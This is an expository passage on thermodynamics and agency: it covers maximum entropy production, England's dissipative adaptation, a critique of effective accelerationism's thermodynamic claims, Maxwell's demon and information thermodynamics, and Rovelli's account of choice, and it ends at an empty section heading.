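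In 2012 the chemist John Ross and colleagues used similar networks to argue against the principle, on the grounds that the rate equations already determine what happens and leave no room for another law. Martyushev and Seleznev (2013), in *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, reply that mechanics has both equations of motion and a principle of least action. In their view, the principle applies only to "complex" systems, whose parts change one another's behaviour. This excludes the networks, whose total entropy production is just the sum over separate reactions. They also restrict the principle to the local relation between forces and flows at each point, which excludes Paltridge's calculation because it maximizes a total for the whole planet. They suggest that his calculation succeeded because the climate problem is nearly linear, but say they have no final answer.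 They call even Ziegler's local version only a working hypothesis far from equilibrium. Polettini (2013), in *Fact-Checking Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime*, presents a simple model that violates it.

### What is held fixed

Even convection fits the principle only under certain conditions. Suppose the top plate is at 300 kelvin and a control system keeps the bottom plate at 320 kelvin. If conduction carries 100 watts and convection 200, the onset of convection doubles entropy production from 0.021 to 0.042 watts per kelvin. If the bottom plate instead has a heater that always delivers 100 watts, convection removes the heat more easily, so the plate cools to, say, 312 kelvin, and entropy production falls from 0.021 to 0.013 watts per kelvin. Martyushev and Seleznev acknowledge several studies of fluids in which fixing the flow instead of the force that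 drives it turns a maximum into a minimum. They object that some of these studies compare the wrong states, such as laminar and turbulent flows with different kinetic energies.

The same issue affects the most recent experimental defence. Han and colleagues suspended silver particles in alcohol and applied a voltage through a fixed resistor, and the particles formed conducting chains. When they connected two vials in parallel, usually only one developed a chain, and entropy production in the other dropped to almost nothing. A good conductor in one vial lowers the voltage across both, leaving too little for a chain to form in the other. Han and colleagues regard this as physical selection of the fastest dissipator.

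For a single vial of resistance R, a supply voltage V and a fixed resistor r,

power in the vial = V²R/(R + r)²

power in the whole circuit = V²/(R + r).

The vial's resistance R falls as chains form. The power dissipated in the vial peaks when R equals the series resistance r, where the circuit's total power is half its maximum, and then declines while the total continues to rise. At R = r/9, the circuit dissipates 90% of its maximum, but the vial dissipates only 9% of that maximum. The chains therefore keep developing well past the point where the vial dissipates most, and only the circuit's total power approaches a maximum. Han and colleagues accept that any such principle must specify whose entropy it means. These results also depend on a constant-voltage supply. With a constant current I, the total power would be I²(R + r), and each new chain would reduce it.

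### A law or a method of inference

Dewar (2009) changed position in *Maximum Entropy Production as an Inference Algorithm*, tentatively suggesting that the principle is a way of turning physical assumptions into predictions rather than a physical law. On this reading, a failed prediction means that the scientist has left out a relevant constraint. This explains why the principle can work for a planet whose winds nobody has modelled and fail for a reaction network whose rates are all known. But it also removes the drive toward organization, because the maximum then describes a scientist's best guess rather than a cause of the air's motion. Martyushev and Seleznev reject this reading and say that an experiment could refute the principle, for instance by showing that a complex system at a transition point most often goes to the state with the least entropy production.

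Opinion was still divided in 2025 and 2026. *The Significance of the Entropic Measure of Time in Natural Sciences* calls the maximum entropy production principle fundamental, while Han and colleagues, who defend it, say it is heavily debated and not generally accepted. *Kinetics of Bose-Einstein condensation of magnons in Yttrium Iron Garnet films* (2025) uses it as a working rule, choosing the temperatures of a gas of magnetic waves to maximize entropy production, but justifies this with recent work on the *minimum* entropy production principle.

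Ray and Boyd (2025) give the most systematic recent test in *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production*. They consider systems that jump at random between states, and compare the steady state with every other probability distribution over those states. The steady state never maximizes entropy production and usually does not minimize it either. However, its entropy production is typically within about 5% of the minimum in networks of 729 states with links between every pair, and far above the minimum in large networks with few links. These results do not show which steady state a system will reach when several are possible. On that question, Ray and Boyd cite some studies that support the highest entropy production and others that support the lowest.

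### From gradients to organisms

The ecologists Eric Schneider and James Kay extended the idea to life, using convection as their model for everything from cells to ecosystems. The claim is that organisms exist because they degrade gradients faster than lifeless matter would. On a planetary scale, there is life on Earth because it turns sunlight into heat more quickly than bare ground does. (The physicist Jeremy England's theory of driven matter, which the pro-technology movement known as effective accelerationism has taken up, is a separate proposal.)

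Meysman and Bruers (2010), in *Ecosystem functioning and maximum entropy production*, tested this proposal on three model food webs in deep-sea mud, where organic matter also oxidizes slowly without organisms. The living system always produced more entropy than the sterile one. With a single consumer, the system was closely analogous to convection. Below a threshold of food supply there was only slow oxidation, and above it a population established itself and entropy production rose. Adding a predator broke the analogy, because the stable state no longer had the highest entropy production. When the predator could also eat the organic matter directly, a larger food supply sometimes reduced entropy production. Meysman and Bruers explain that consumers' bodies are a new gradient, which predators exploit.

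Their result supports the modest claim that life speeds up dissipation. The stronger claim, that organisms persist because they speed up dissipation, needs more support. Han and colleagues' silver chains suppress their rivals by using up the voltage, but bacteria persist by turning food into more bacteria. A mutant that burned glucose twice as fast but put none of the energy into growth would dissipate more and leave no descendants.

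As a test for agency, the principle excludes a rock, which has no flow to maximize, but it includes convection cells and flames along with bacteria. It also gives every system the same goal. If a bacterium's goal were to maximize entropy production, burning would achieve it better than finding glucose. Nor can the principle identify a thermostat's target, since the dial can be set to dissipate more or less, or a chess program's goal, since the computer gives off much the same heat whether the program is designed to win or to lose.

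## Dissipative adaptation: how driven matter can come to look adapted

The physicist Jeremy England proposed that driven matter tends to end up in arrangements that absorbed and dissipated a lot of work while forming. He calls this dissipative adaptation. It concerns the heat released on the way to a state, whereas the maximum entropy production principle concerns the rate at which a system dissipates once it is in that state.

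When a tangle of springs is shaken at a steady rhythm, some arrangements happen to resonate with the shaking. They absorb more energy, which can push the tangle over barriers into new arrangements. If the energy then escapes as heat, it can't push the tangle back. Over time the tangle accumulates changes that happened while it was absorbing energy well, and it may come to look designed for that rhythm.

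### Crooks's relation

The theory starts from an exact result that the physicist Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. Suppose a system exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T while a drive does work on it. For any microscopic path that the system can take,

P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(Q/kT),

where Q is the heat that the system releases along the path. On the reversed path, every particle retraces its steps and the drive also runs backward.

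This has the same form as the fluctuation theorem in Dewar's derivation, and it too compares a path only with its reversal. A coin that falls off a table and comes to rest releases about 0.04 joules of heat, or roughly 10¹⁹ kT, which is why nobody sees a coin absorb heat from the floor and jump back up.

### The least heat a replicator can release

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, used Crooks's relation to find the minimum heat that a self-replicating system must produce. Let macrostate I be a flask of broth with one bacterium in it, and macrostate II the same flask with two. Averaging over all the paths from I to II gives

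P(II→I) / P(I→II) = ⟨exp(−ΔS_tot/k)⟩.

Here P(I→II) is the probability that a flask in I will be in II after a given time, and P(II→I) is the probability of going back in the same time. The angle brackets denote the average. ΔS_tot is the total rise in entropy, made up of Q/T in the surroundings and ΔS in the flask. The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so

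⟨Q⟩/T + ΔS ≥ k ln [P(I→II) / P(II→I)].

The ordinary second law requires only that the left side be non-negative. England's version sets a higher minimum for any change that is harder to undo than to do. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) derived the same relation from deterministic equations of motion instead of the random ones England had used.

Now take a replicator that copies itself at rate g and falls back into its raw materials at rate δ. If each copying releases heat q and changes the internal entropy by Δs, then

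q/T + Δs ≥ k ln(g/δ).

A replicator that releases more heat can therefore grow faster, but nothing in the formula makes it do so.

The bound also implies that more durable molecules must release more energy to copy themselves at the same speed. England considered an RNA molecule that doubles every hour and whose bonds last about four years in water. Each new bond must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. The equivalent bond in DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, so DNA could not copy itself that fast by this reaction. Cells copy DNA much faster, but they use enzymes that use additional energy to clamp themselves to the strand.

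For the bacterium *E. coli*, England estimated the chance that two cells become one within a division time of 20 minutes. One cell must fall apart completely. The other would normally divide in that time, so one of its daughters must fall apart too. A cell contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, which hold its proteins together, and each lasts about 600 years. England used the chance that all of them break as a generous upper limit on the chance that a cell turns back into its food.

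The resulting minimum is about 42kT of heat per peptide bond, with a correction of at most about 10kT for internal entropy. A real cell releases about 220kT per bond, or 1.5 billionths of a joule in total, which is less than six times the minimum. In an earlier version, a 2012 preprint, England modelled the cell's disintegration differently and got a minimum of 75kT, which put the cell within a factor of three of it. Both figures are probably too low, because neither calculation includes how unlikely carbon dioxide is to turn back into oxygen and food.

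### Comparing two outcomes

The replication bound says nothing about whether replicators will appear. For that, one has to compare different futures, and Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, did so by dividing the relation for one outcome by the relation for another. For a system that starts in I and might reach either II or III, their result is

ln [P(I→II) / P(I→III)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + Δ⟨Q⟩/kT − ΔΦ,

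where each Δ means the value for II minus the value for III.

Ω is the number of microstates that an outcome covers. Other things being equal, a disordered outcome is more likely than an ordered one, as in ordinary thermodynamics.

R is the probability of returning to I in the same time if the drive runs backward. It measures kinetic accessibility, meaning how easily the system can cross the barriers between the start and the outcome. A higher chance of return makes an outcome more likely, because a lower barrier speeds up movement in both directions.

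⟨Q⟩ is the average heat released during the transition. By conservation of energy, this heat comes from a fall in the system's own energy or from work done by the drive. Without a drive, it can come only from the fall in energy, so undriven matter tends to settle into low-energy states. With a drive, it can also come from work, and some arrangements absorb much more work from the drive than others.

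Φ corrects for fluctuations in the heat, making an outcome less likely the more its heat varies. If the heat follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then Φ = σ²/(2(kT)²). Suppose the paths to II release 20kT on average with a standard deviation of 2kT, and those to III release 30kT with a standard deviation of 6kT. Subtracting Φ from the average heat, in units of kT, gives 20 − 2 = 18 for II and 30 − 18 = 12 for III. If the other terms are equal, II is about 400 times as likely as III, even though its paths release less heat on average, because that heat varies less.

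Perunov and colleagues illustrate the equation with a particle in the middle of three states in a row, separated by barriers of height B. A drive moves the left-hand state and its barrier together, up to B/2 above and below their starting levels, so a particle on the left always has to climb B to return, as does one on the right. When the left barrier is at its lowest, the particle hops left exp(B/2kT) times as fast as it hops right. For B = 10kT, that is 148 times as fast, or about 27 times as fast when averaged over the whole cycle. A leftward hop when the barrier is lowest releases B/2 of heat, while a rightward hop releases none.

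Resonance explains how the arrangement of a system can affect the work it absorbs. A mass m on a spring of stiffness s, with friction b and a driving force f sin(ωt), absorbs on average

power = f²bω² / 2[(s − mω²)² + b²ω²].

The power is greatest when s = mω². If bω is a tenth of mω², doubling the stiffness from this value cuts the power to about a hundredth of its maximum. A large collection of particles has many such modes of vibration, whose frequencies depend on how the particles are arranged.

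None of this requires self-replication. The version published in 2016 applies the equation to two competing kinds of self-replicator, but only as one example.

### Simulations and experiments

The simulation closest to the original idea is Kachman, Owen and England's *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (2017). They simulated small particles that jostle in a fluid and react with one another while a periodic force pushes on them. Structures emerged that resonated at the frequency of the drive, and the additional work they absorbed was key to stabilizing them. But in one case, quoted in Marsh's *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), the particles passed through strongly absorbing arrangements before reaching final states that were hard to leave and "less capable of absorbing work than their predecessors".

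In *Drive-specific adaptation in disordered mechanical networks of bistable springs*, Kedia, Pan and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in simulated networks of springs that each have two stable lengths. Under a repeated pattern of forces, the networks settled into arrangements that absorbed unusually little work from that pattern. This could also be called adaptation, although it is the opposite of resonance, in which a system absorbs an unusually large amount of work from the forces driving it.

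Horowitz and England (2017) simulated random reaction networks of 25 chemicals. The surroundings could drive some reactions strongly, but only at rare combinations of concentrations. Over long times, the networks were biased toward states where the driving was extreme. Such states look fine-tuned, since a random choice of concentrations would almost never produce one.

Laboratory results are less direct. Ito and colleagues let silver nanoparticles clump together under 1,064-nanometre laser light. The clumps were 50 to 100 nanometres across and resonated closer to the laser's wavelength than single particles did. This fits the theory, but the researchers did not measure the heat released along competing routes. In a 2017 experiment at Berkeley Lab, pieces of plastic straw attached to flat chips floated on water and glycerin and synchronized in response to sound from a computer speaker.

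Te Brinke and colleagues (2018) put FtsZ, a protein that helps bacteria divide, in droplets that controlled its access to a chemical fuel. The protein formed fibrils that grew at their tips and then split in two. The team described this as dissipative adaptation, but explained it through diffusion, reaction rates and capillary forces. The experiment shows that a fuelled material can grow and divide, but not that dissipation selected this outcome over others.

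Chvykov and colleagues (2021) changed the quantity that does the predicting. They put three small robots with flapping arms inside a ring, where the robots pushed one another around. The robots had no means of coordinating, yet with a regular arm movement they fell into repeating collective dances. The team explained this by "rattling", a measure of how violently and randomly a given arrangement moves under the drive. An arrangement that rattles a lot soon turns into something else, so the group spends most of its time in arrangements that rattle little. The approximate rule is

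probability of an arrangement ∝ exp(−γ × rattling),

with γ a positive constant for the system. When the researchers made the arm movements random, the order disappeared. The rule has an advantage over England's equation in that one can estimate rattling from short observations of the motion. It holds only when the dynamics are messy enough to resemble random wandering.

Physicists have also extended the idea to quantum systems. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) found that the most adapted state of a simple system with three energy levels was the one whose history had the highest work absorption. *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) found that systems with a few levels could settle into either high or low dissipation. Together, the results support the fairly weak claim that a drive can select states that absorb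 either unusually large or unusually small amounts of energy from it, depending on the system.

### From histories to structures

Brown and Sivak (2019), in *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines*, summarize England's conclusion as "systems are more likely to follow trajectories that have higher dissipation", but they leave out the conditions. Marsh reports an anonymous referee's objection that a path which absorbs work is more likely than its own reversal, but not necessarily more likely than a completely different path from the same starting point.

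R can reverse the conclusion. Suppose II involves 30kT more heat than III but lies behind higher barriers, so its return probability is e⁴⁰ times smaller. If the other terms are equal, II is about 22,000 times less likely than III. We also can't assume that R stays fixed as the heat increases, because by Crooks's relation more heat goes with a lower chance of reversal. Perunov and colleagues kept R equal in their three-state example only by moving the barrier and the state together.

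They acknowledge that calculating R requires knowing the rates of all the transitions the system can make, and that someone who knew those could simulate the system instead. The fluctuation term is also difficult to calculate, since extremely rare paths can dominate an average of exponentials. They deal with this by averaging only over typical paths, which also restricts R to the reversals of typical paths.

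In reply to the larger objection, they argue that many particles can be arranged in so many ways that a large and varied group of outcomes should have about the same Ω and R. Within that group, the likely outcomes will be those with reliably high dissipation. England has described this as a speculative hypothesis that needs testing in particular systems. It is a reasonable expectation within the group, but it does not show that the group contains the most likely outcome overall. Something disordered and easily reached may still be far more probable than anything that looks adapted.

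Sarkar and England (2018), in *Design of conditions for self-replication*, studied a model with 14 kinds of molecule and 180 reactions. When they allowed only a few reactions to run, cycles in which a molecule promotes its own production were rare. When they allowed nearly all the reactions, side reactions used up the ingredients of every cycle. Exponential growth was most likely when they allowed an intermediate number. Predicting replicators in this system requires knowing the network of reactions as well as the available energy.

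England also warns that a structure with a dissipative history may not go on dissipating. A note at the right pitch can make a glass vibrate until it breaks, and the most likely result may be a pile of shards that absorbed energy strongly in the past but no longer resonate with the note. Close to equilibrium, the theory is compatible with Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production, because the additional entropy is produced on the way to the steady state. *The world beyond physics* (2022) calls England's picture elegant but considers it an open question whether it describes real living systems.

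### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism is a movement to speed up technological progress, especially in AI. One of its founders, writing as Beff Jezos, cites *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* in support of a "thermodynamic bias" toward futures with larger and smarter civilizations, which find and use more free energy. Its supporters aim to follow this "will of the universe".

England's equation describes a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature while something outside does work on it. It does not apply to the universe as a whole, because nobody knows of anything outside the universe that does such work. The Earth fits better, since it receives sunlight from outside and radiates heat into space. But most of the sunlight the Earth absorbs eventually becomes heat, whether it lands on a leaf or on bare soil. Mercury intercepts about as much sunlight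 in total as the Earth and has no life. Whether a planet develops life depends on its chemistry, which enters the equation mainly through the terms that nobody can calculate.

Even if the universe did tend towards whatever produces the most entropy, that tendency would not favour civilizations, because black hole mergers produce far more. Suppose a civilization captured all the light of the Milky Way's stars, about 10³⁷ watts, and released it as heat at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. It would produce about 4 × 10³⁶ joules per kelvin of entropy every second. A merger of two black holes, each with three times the mass of the Sun, produces about 2 × 10⁵⁵ joules per kelvin. The civilization would need more than a hundred billion years to match that. If it prevented one such merger to protect an inhabited planet, it would lower the universe's entropy production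 overall.

The fact that physics favours an outcome also does not show that people should want it. High infant mortality was natural for most of human history, but that was no reason to preserve it. A real thermodynamic bias need not favour humans, or anything with experiences, over a system that spread faster. If people can choose whether to follow the bias, they still need a reason to follow it, and the equation cannot provide one.

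### Resonance without a goal

A resonant structure can look adapted because its properties match its surroundings. Suppose a network of springs driven at five cycles per second has settled into an arrangement that resonates at that frequency, and the drive then changes to seven. The network now absorbs a different amount of energy, and random jolts may eventually carry it into another arrangement. Unlike a thermostat responding to a cold room, the network does this without measuring the new frequency, comparing it with a target or correcting an error.

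Unlike a bacterium, the network also cannot fail. The ringing glass and the broken shards are both possible results of absorbing work, and dissipative adaptation gives no reason to call either a mistake. The replication bound doesn't distinguish a dividing bacterium from a fire spreading from candle to candle either, since both release heat and are hard to reverse.

Perunov and colleagues consider it an advantage that they can define adaptation without deciding where one organism ends and another begins. This is a serious omission for an account of agency, because an agent has to be distinct from its surroundings. England acknowledges the difficulty in a 2012 preprint, writing that in the physics of the atoms there is no more agency in a bacterium than in the sugar it eats. The replicator appears only when someone, such as a microbiologist counting cells, decides which arrangements of atoms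 to call a bacterium.

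## Information as a resource: from Maxwell's demon to feedback control

Feedback control is the engineering term for what a device such as a thermostat does when it measures a system and acts on the result. Physicists argued for a long time over whether an intelligent being could break the second law of thermodynamics, and in the process they worked out how much energy a measurement can make available.

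### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

In a letter of 1867, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that guards a tiny door between two chambers of gas at the same temperature. Lord Kelvin later named it a demon. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one chamber warms and the other cools, though nobody has done any work on the gas. An engine could then run on the temperature difference.

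*A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) explains why a door that only fast molecules can push open cannot replace the demon. The physicist Marian Smoluchowski showed that heat shakes the door too, so it flaps open at random and lets molecules through both ways. His result did not settle whether a device could succeed by gathering information.

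In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a box containing one molecule, kept at temperature T by its surroundings. The demon slides a thin partition into the middle and finds out which half the molecule is in. It then attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the partition toward the empty half. When the partition reaches the end wall, the molecule has the whole box again. A molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, so the work it does as its space grows from V/2 to V is

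W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2,

or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The energy comes from the surroundings, whose heat keeps the molecule moving as it pushes. The box is back in its original state, so the only change seems to be that heat from a single source has become work, which the second law forbids.

Szilard assumed that the measurement must produce at least enough entropy to compensate, but did not settle whether measuring, recording or forgetting produced it. Léon Brillouin later tried to defend the second law by arguing that acquiring the information produces the entropy.

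### The cost of forgetting

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing a memory releases a minimum amount of heat. Resetting a one-bit memory to 0 turns both 0 and 1 into 0, so nobody can work out the input from the output. If the two were equally likely, the memory's entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero. The entropy of the surroundings must then rise by at least k ln 2, so at temperature T they receive at least kT ln 2 of heat. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) point out in *Information and thermodynamics* that writing over unknown contents is the same operation as a reset, though people sometimes describe this heat as the minimum for writing a bit.

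According to *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), Charles Bennett and Oliver Penrose independently used Landauer's result to explain what is wrong with the demon. In principle, a demon can copy the molecule's position into a blank memory without releasing heat, but it needs a blank memory again to repeat the cycle. The table tracks the entropy in bits, counting only which half of the box the molecule may occupy, what the memory may contain, and the change in the surroundings.

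| Stage | Molecule | Memory | Molecule and memory jointly | Surroundings, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the measurement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the measurement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the expansion | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| After the reset | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The measurement leaves the joint entropy of the molecule and the memory at one bit because the memory records which side of the box the molecule is on. During the expansion, the molecule spreads through the box, and the record no longer indicates where it is. Resetting the memory then returns to the surroundings all the heat that the engine had turned into work. A demon can put off the reset only while it has blank memory left.

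### A second law with feedback

Real detectors make mistakes, and real controllers do not always use what they learn. Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, found the limit for any measurement followed by an action that depends on its outcome. For a system at a single temperature, it is

W_ext ≤ −ΔF + kT I.

W_ext is the work extracted, ΔF the change in the system's free energy, T the temperature of the surroundings and I the mutual information between the system and the reading. I is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If I is zero, the limit is the ordinary second law. In Szilard's engine ΔF is zero and I is ln 2, and the engine reaches the limit.

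Suppose the demon's detector is wrong one time in ten. A reading then provides 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits. The demon can no longer let the partition travel all the way, because after a wrong reading it would be squeezing the molecule into no space at all, which takes unlimited work. It does best to stop when the favoured side fills nine-tenths of the box. The average work is then

0.9 kT ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 kT ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 kT,

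which is again exactly the limit.

Sagawa and Ueda later showed, under certain assumptions, that measuring and resetting together require at least kT I of work, so the demon cannot extract more work than it uses. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) lists the assumptions behind their results, such as a perfectly reversible feedback step, and analyses more general processes that may not satisfy them.

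The inequality limits only the average over many runs. For a system driven without feedback, the physicist Christopher Jarzynski had found an exact relation that covers the fluctuations too:

⟨exp[−(W − ΔF)/kT]⟩ = 1.

Here W is the work done on the system in a single run, and the angle brackets denote the average over runs. Sagawa and Ueda (2009), in *Generalized Jarzynski Equality under Nonequilibrium Feedback Control*, extended it to

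⟨exp[−(W − ΔF)/kT − I]⟩ = 1,

where I is now the information from one run, ln[P(y|x)/P(y)]. The system's state at the measurement is x and the reading is y. P(y|x) is the probability of that reading in that state, and P(y) is its probability overall. In Szilard's engine, every run has W = −kT ln 2, ΔF = 0 and I = ln 2, so the exponent is zero and the average is 1.

Leaving I out of the exponent changes the average from 1 to a number γ, which measures how effectively the controller uses its information. Experimenters can find γ separately by running each possible sequence of actions backward, without feedback, and adding up the probabilities of getting the original readings again. γ is 2 for Szilard's engine and 1 for a controller that takes a perfect reading and ignores it, although I is ln 2 in both cases.

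### Building the demon

In *Information heat engine* (2010), Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues pinned a particle made of 287-nanometre beads to a glass surface so that it could only rotate. An electric field gave it an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, with barriers of about 3kT and a slope of about 1.1kT per turn. Left alone, the particle jumped down more often than up. A camera and computer checked its angle every 44 milliseconds. If a random jolt had carried it into a chosen region, the computer shifted the field 1.1 milliseconds later, so that the particle tended to settle on a higher step.

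The particle climbed the stairs, gaining on average 0.062kT more free energy per cycle than the work done on it. The readings supplied 0.22 nats of information per cycle, so this excess was 28% of the maximum the information allowed. When the computer waited too long before shifting the field, the particle went down instead. The relation with γ held over a broad range of delays.

The second law still holds because the computer uses far more energy than the particle gains. If the computer draws 100 watts, it uses more than 10²² times the power that the particle gains from the information.

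Bérut and colleagues measured the heat released by erasing one bit, and published their first results in 2012. They held a glass bead with a laser that switched rapidly between two spots a micrometre apart. The bead represented 0 in the left spot and 1 in the right. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the spots from more than 8kT to 2.2kT, moved the surrounding water so that it dragged the bead left, and raised the barrier again. Slower erasures released less heat. Extrapolating to very slow erasures gave 0.72kT, close to Landauer's minimum of 0.69kT, with an uncertainty of about 0.15kT on each measurement. Some individual runs released less than the minimum, which applies only to the average.

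The bead did not always end up on the left, so Bérut and colleagues averaged over the runs in which it did. This selection matters because unreliable erasure has a lower minimum heat, only 0.19kT at 80% success.

*Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (Koski, Maisi and colleagues, 2014) came closer to Szilard's design. The box was a pair of tiny metal islands at about 0.1 kelvin, and an extra electron on one of them served as the molecule. A detector showed which island held the electron, a quick change of voltage trapped it there, and a slow return to the original voltage let it absorb heat and do work. Over 2,944 cycles the engine delivered an average of 0.75kT ln 2. Cycles that trapped the electron correctly delivered about 0.9kT ln 2, and the rest wasted energy. Without the measurement, half the cycles would have gone wrong and each cycle would have used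 an average of 1.55kT ln 2.

### How much a controller has to know

Most controllers are not trying to extract work from heat. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, ask instead how far a controller can reduce the Shannon entropy of the system it acts on. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, and a closed-loop controller measures it first. If X is the state of the system beforehand and C the action chosen, their theorem is

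ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

ΔH_closed is the entropy that the closed-loop controller removes. ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop controller could remove from any starting distribution. Each bit of information the closed-loop controller gathers lets it remove at most one bit of entropy beyond ΔH_open.

A switch is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without information about the switch's position, the controller cannot reduce the uncertainty, since flipping an unknown switch leaves it unknown. With a perfect sensor, it can always set the switch to 0, removing the full bit of uncertainty. With a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, the switch ends at 0 nine times in ten, and the controller removes 0.53 bits, exactly as much as the sensor supplies.

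The proof groups the runs by the action the controller took. Grouping the states this way reduces their average entropy by I(X;C). In the runs where the controller chose to flip, it did what a blind controller that always flips would do, so it removed at most ΔH_open from that group's entropy. The same is true of every other action. Recombining the groups cannot reduce the entropy below the average within them, so the total reduction is at most ΔH_open + I(X;C).

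If the controller also has a third action, "set to 0", it can remove the whole bit of entropy without measuring the state, because the action takes both states to 0. Similarly, a marble released anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom. A fall in entropy is therefore evidence of information only when it is larger than the surroundings could have produced without information.

In chaotic systems, small uncertainties grow, so a controller needs information just to keep entropy from rising. If the uncertainty doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step.

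Researchers in agent foundations use the theorem to infer how much information a system has from what it achieves. *Proof Explained* gives the example of a controller that tries to guess a hidden string of five bits. If the guess is right, the string becomes 00000, and otherwise nothing changes. A blind controller can remove at most one bit of entropy. If all 32 strings are equally likely at first and an observer sees the entropy fall from 5 bits to 2.83, the controller has removed 2.17 bits, so it must have had at least 1.17 bits of information. The controller in the example could see four of the five bits, so this lower bound may be far below the actual amount.

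The inference can also fail completely. Suppose a computer wipes a million random bits when someone types the right four-digit code. Knowing the code takes only about 13 bits of information, and the theorem does not require even that, since a blind controller that always typed 0000 could remove a million bits if that happened to be the code.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, prove a related result about knowledge of how the world works. They assume a world with n states and m actions, in which every rule for moving between states is equally likely beforehand. A fixed policy that is optimal for any non-constant reward then carries exactly n log₂ m bits about the rules, which is 20 bits for ten states and four actions. A lookup table that lists one action for each state can hold exactly that many bits, so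 the result does not show that an optimal agent has anything more like a model of the world than such a table.

### Information or a gradient

These results suggest dividing far-from-equilibrium systems into those that need only a flow of energy or matter to maintain their order and those whose order also depends on measurements. *Performance limits of information engines* (2024) illustrates the difference with a microscopic bead in water. A conventional engine drags the bead upward, and the work supplied equals the heat released plus the bead's gain in free energy. An information engine does no work on the bead, and the energy to lift it comes from the water's heat.

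A convection cell belongs with the first group, because the flow of heat is enough to maintain it. The liquid contains plenty of mutual information, since the temperature at one point helps predict the motion at another. But no part of the cell keeps a record of another part and acts on that record.

The thermostat uses information to control when heat enters the room, not as fuel. At room temperature, one bit can yield at most 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work, while a one-kilowatt heater uses 1,000 joules every second. If the thermostat received last week's readings instead of current ones, the heater might use just as much electricity, but the room would no longer stay near 20 degrees.

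A molecular motor is harder to classify. Kinesin, for example, is a protein that hauls cargo along filaments inside cells, using a chemical fuel called ATP. The fuel could push such a motor forward, in what is called a power stroke. Or random jolts could carry the motor forward while the fuel is used to block the way back, much as Toyabe's computer did with the particle. *Thermodynamics of Information* (2023) cites a study that found motors are most efficient when they combine the two mechanisms.

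Even with the blocking mechanism, the motor can be correctly described in two ways, which differ only in where someone draws the boundary. One description treats part of the motor as a controller that measures the rest, which adds the term kT I to the thermodynamic accounts. The other treats the motor and its fuel as a single chemical engine, for which the ordinary second law is enough. The boundary is easier to draw for the thermostat, because its sensor is a separate part that an engineer can unplug.

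### Rovelli's account of choice

The demon turns information into work. In *Agency in Physics*, Carlo Rovelli (2020) proposes that agency is a mechanism that does something closer to the reverse, turning low entropy into information.

Someone who picks one of N alternatives produces log₂ N bits of information, because no one could have predicted the choice from the macroscopic state of the world. Rovelli argues that choosing is irreversible, so entropy must increase, and that this increase makes the new information possible. The increase also explains why agents affect the future and not the past, even though the microscopic laws work equally well in both directions of time.

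Rovelli's model has a warm body, the agent, in occasional contact with a cooler world made of N parts. At each contact, some heat Q usually passes from the agent to one of the parts, chosen at random, which stays warmer than the others for a while. This selects one alternative out of N and raises the total entropy by

ΔS = Q/T_w − Q/T_a,

where T_a is the temperature of the agent and T_w that of the world. Rovelli requires ΔS to be larger than the information produced, or k ln N in thermodynamic units. For eight alternatives, an agent at 310 kelvin and a world at 293, Q must be at least 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If the temperatures are equal, no choice is possible.

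The bound assumes that choosing is irreversible, but Szilard's engine gives reason to doubt this for microscopic choices. Sliding in the partition leaves the molecule in one of two halves. This is a one-bit selection, and an ideal partition makes it reversibly. For people, the bound makes no practical difference because their bodies release far more heat than it requires.

The model sets an extremely permissive criterion for agency. A candle that spits a drop of hot wax onto one of eight tiles meets it. Barzegar and colleagues object that Rovelli's notion applies to any interacting physical system. Rovelli accepts that it does in a wide sense, and distinguishes kinds of agent by why they act as they do. A meteorite hitting the Moon is an external agent, because people studying the Moon's surface ignore where it came from. A computer that controls a door is an internal agent, whose workings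 someone could reconstruct. A person is an independent agent, whose workings are too complex to reconstruct.

Rovelli says that calling something an agent always means leaving some physical links out of the description. A person would therefore stop being an independent agent if scientists learned to reconstruct what happens in the brain, even if nothing about the person had changed. A chess program already counts as an internal agent. Its rules fix each move, so on this account its choice produces no entropy, however well it plays.

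### Whether feedback is enough

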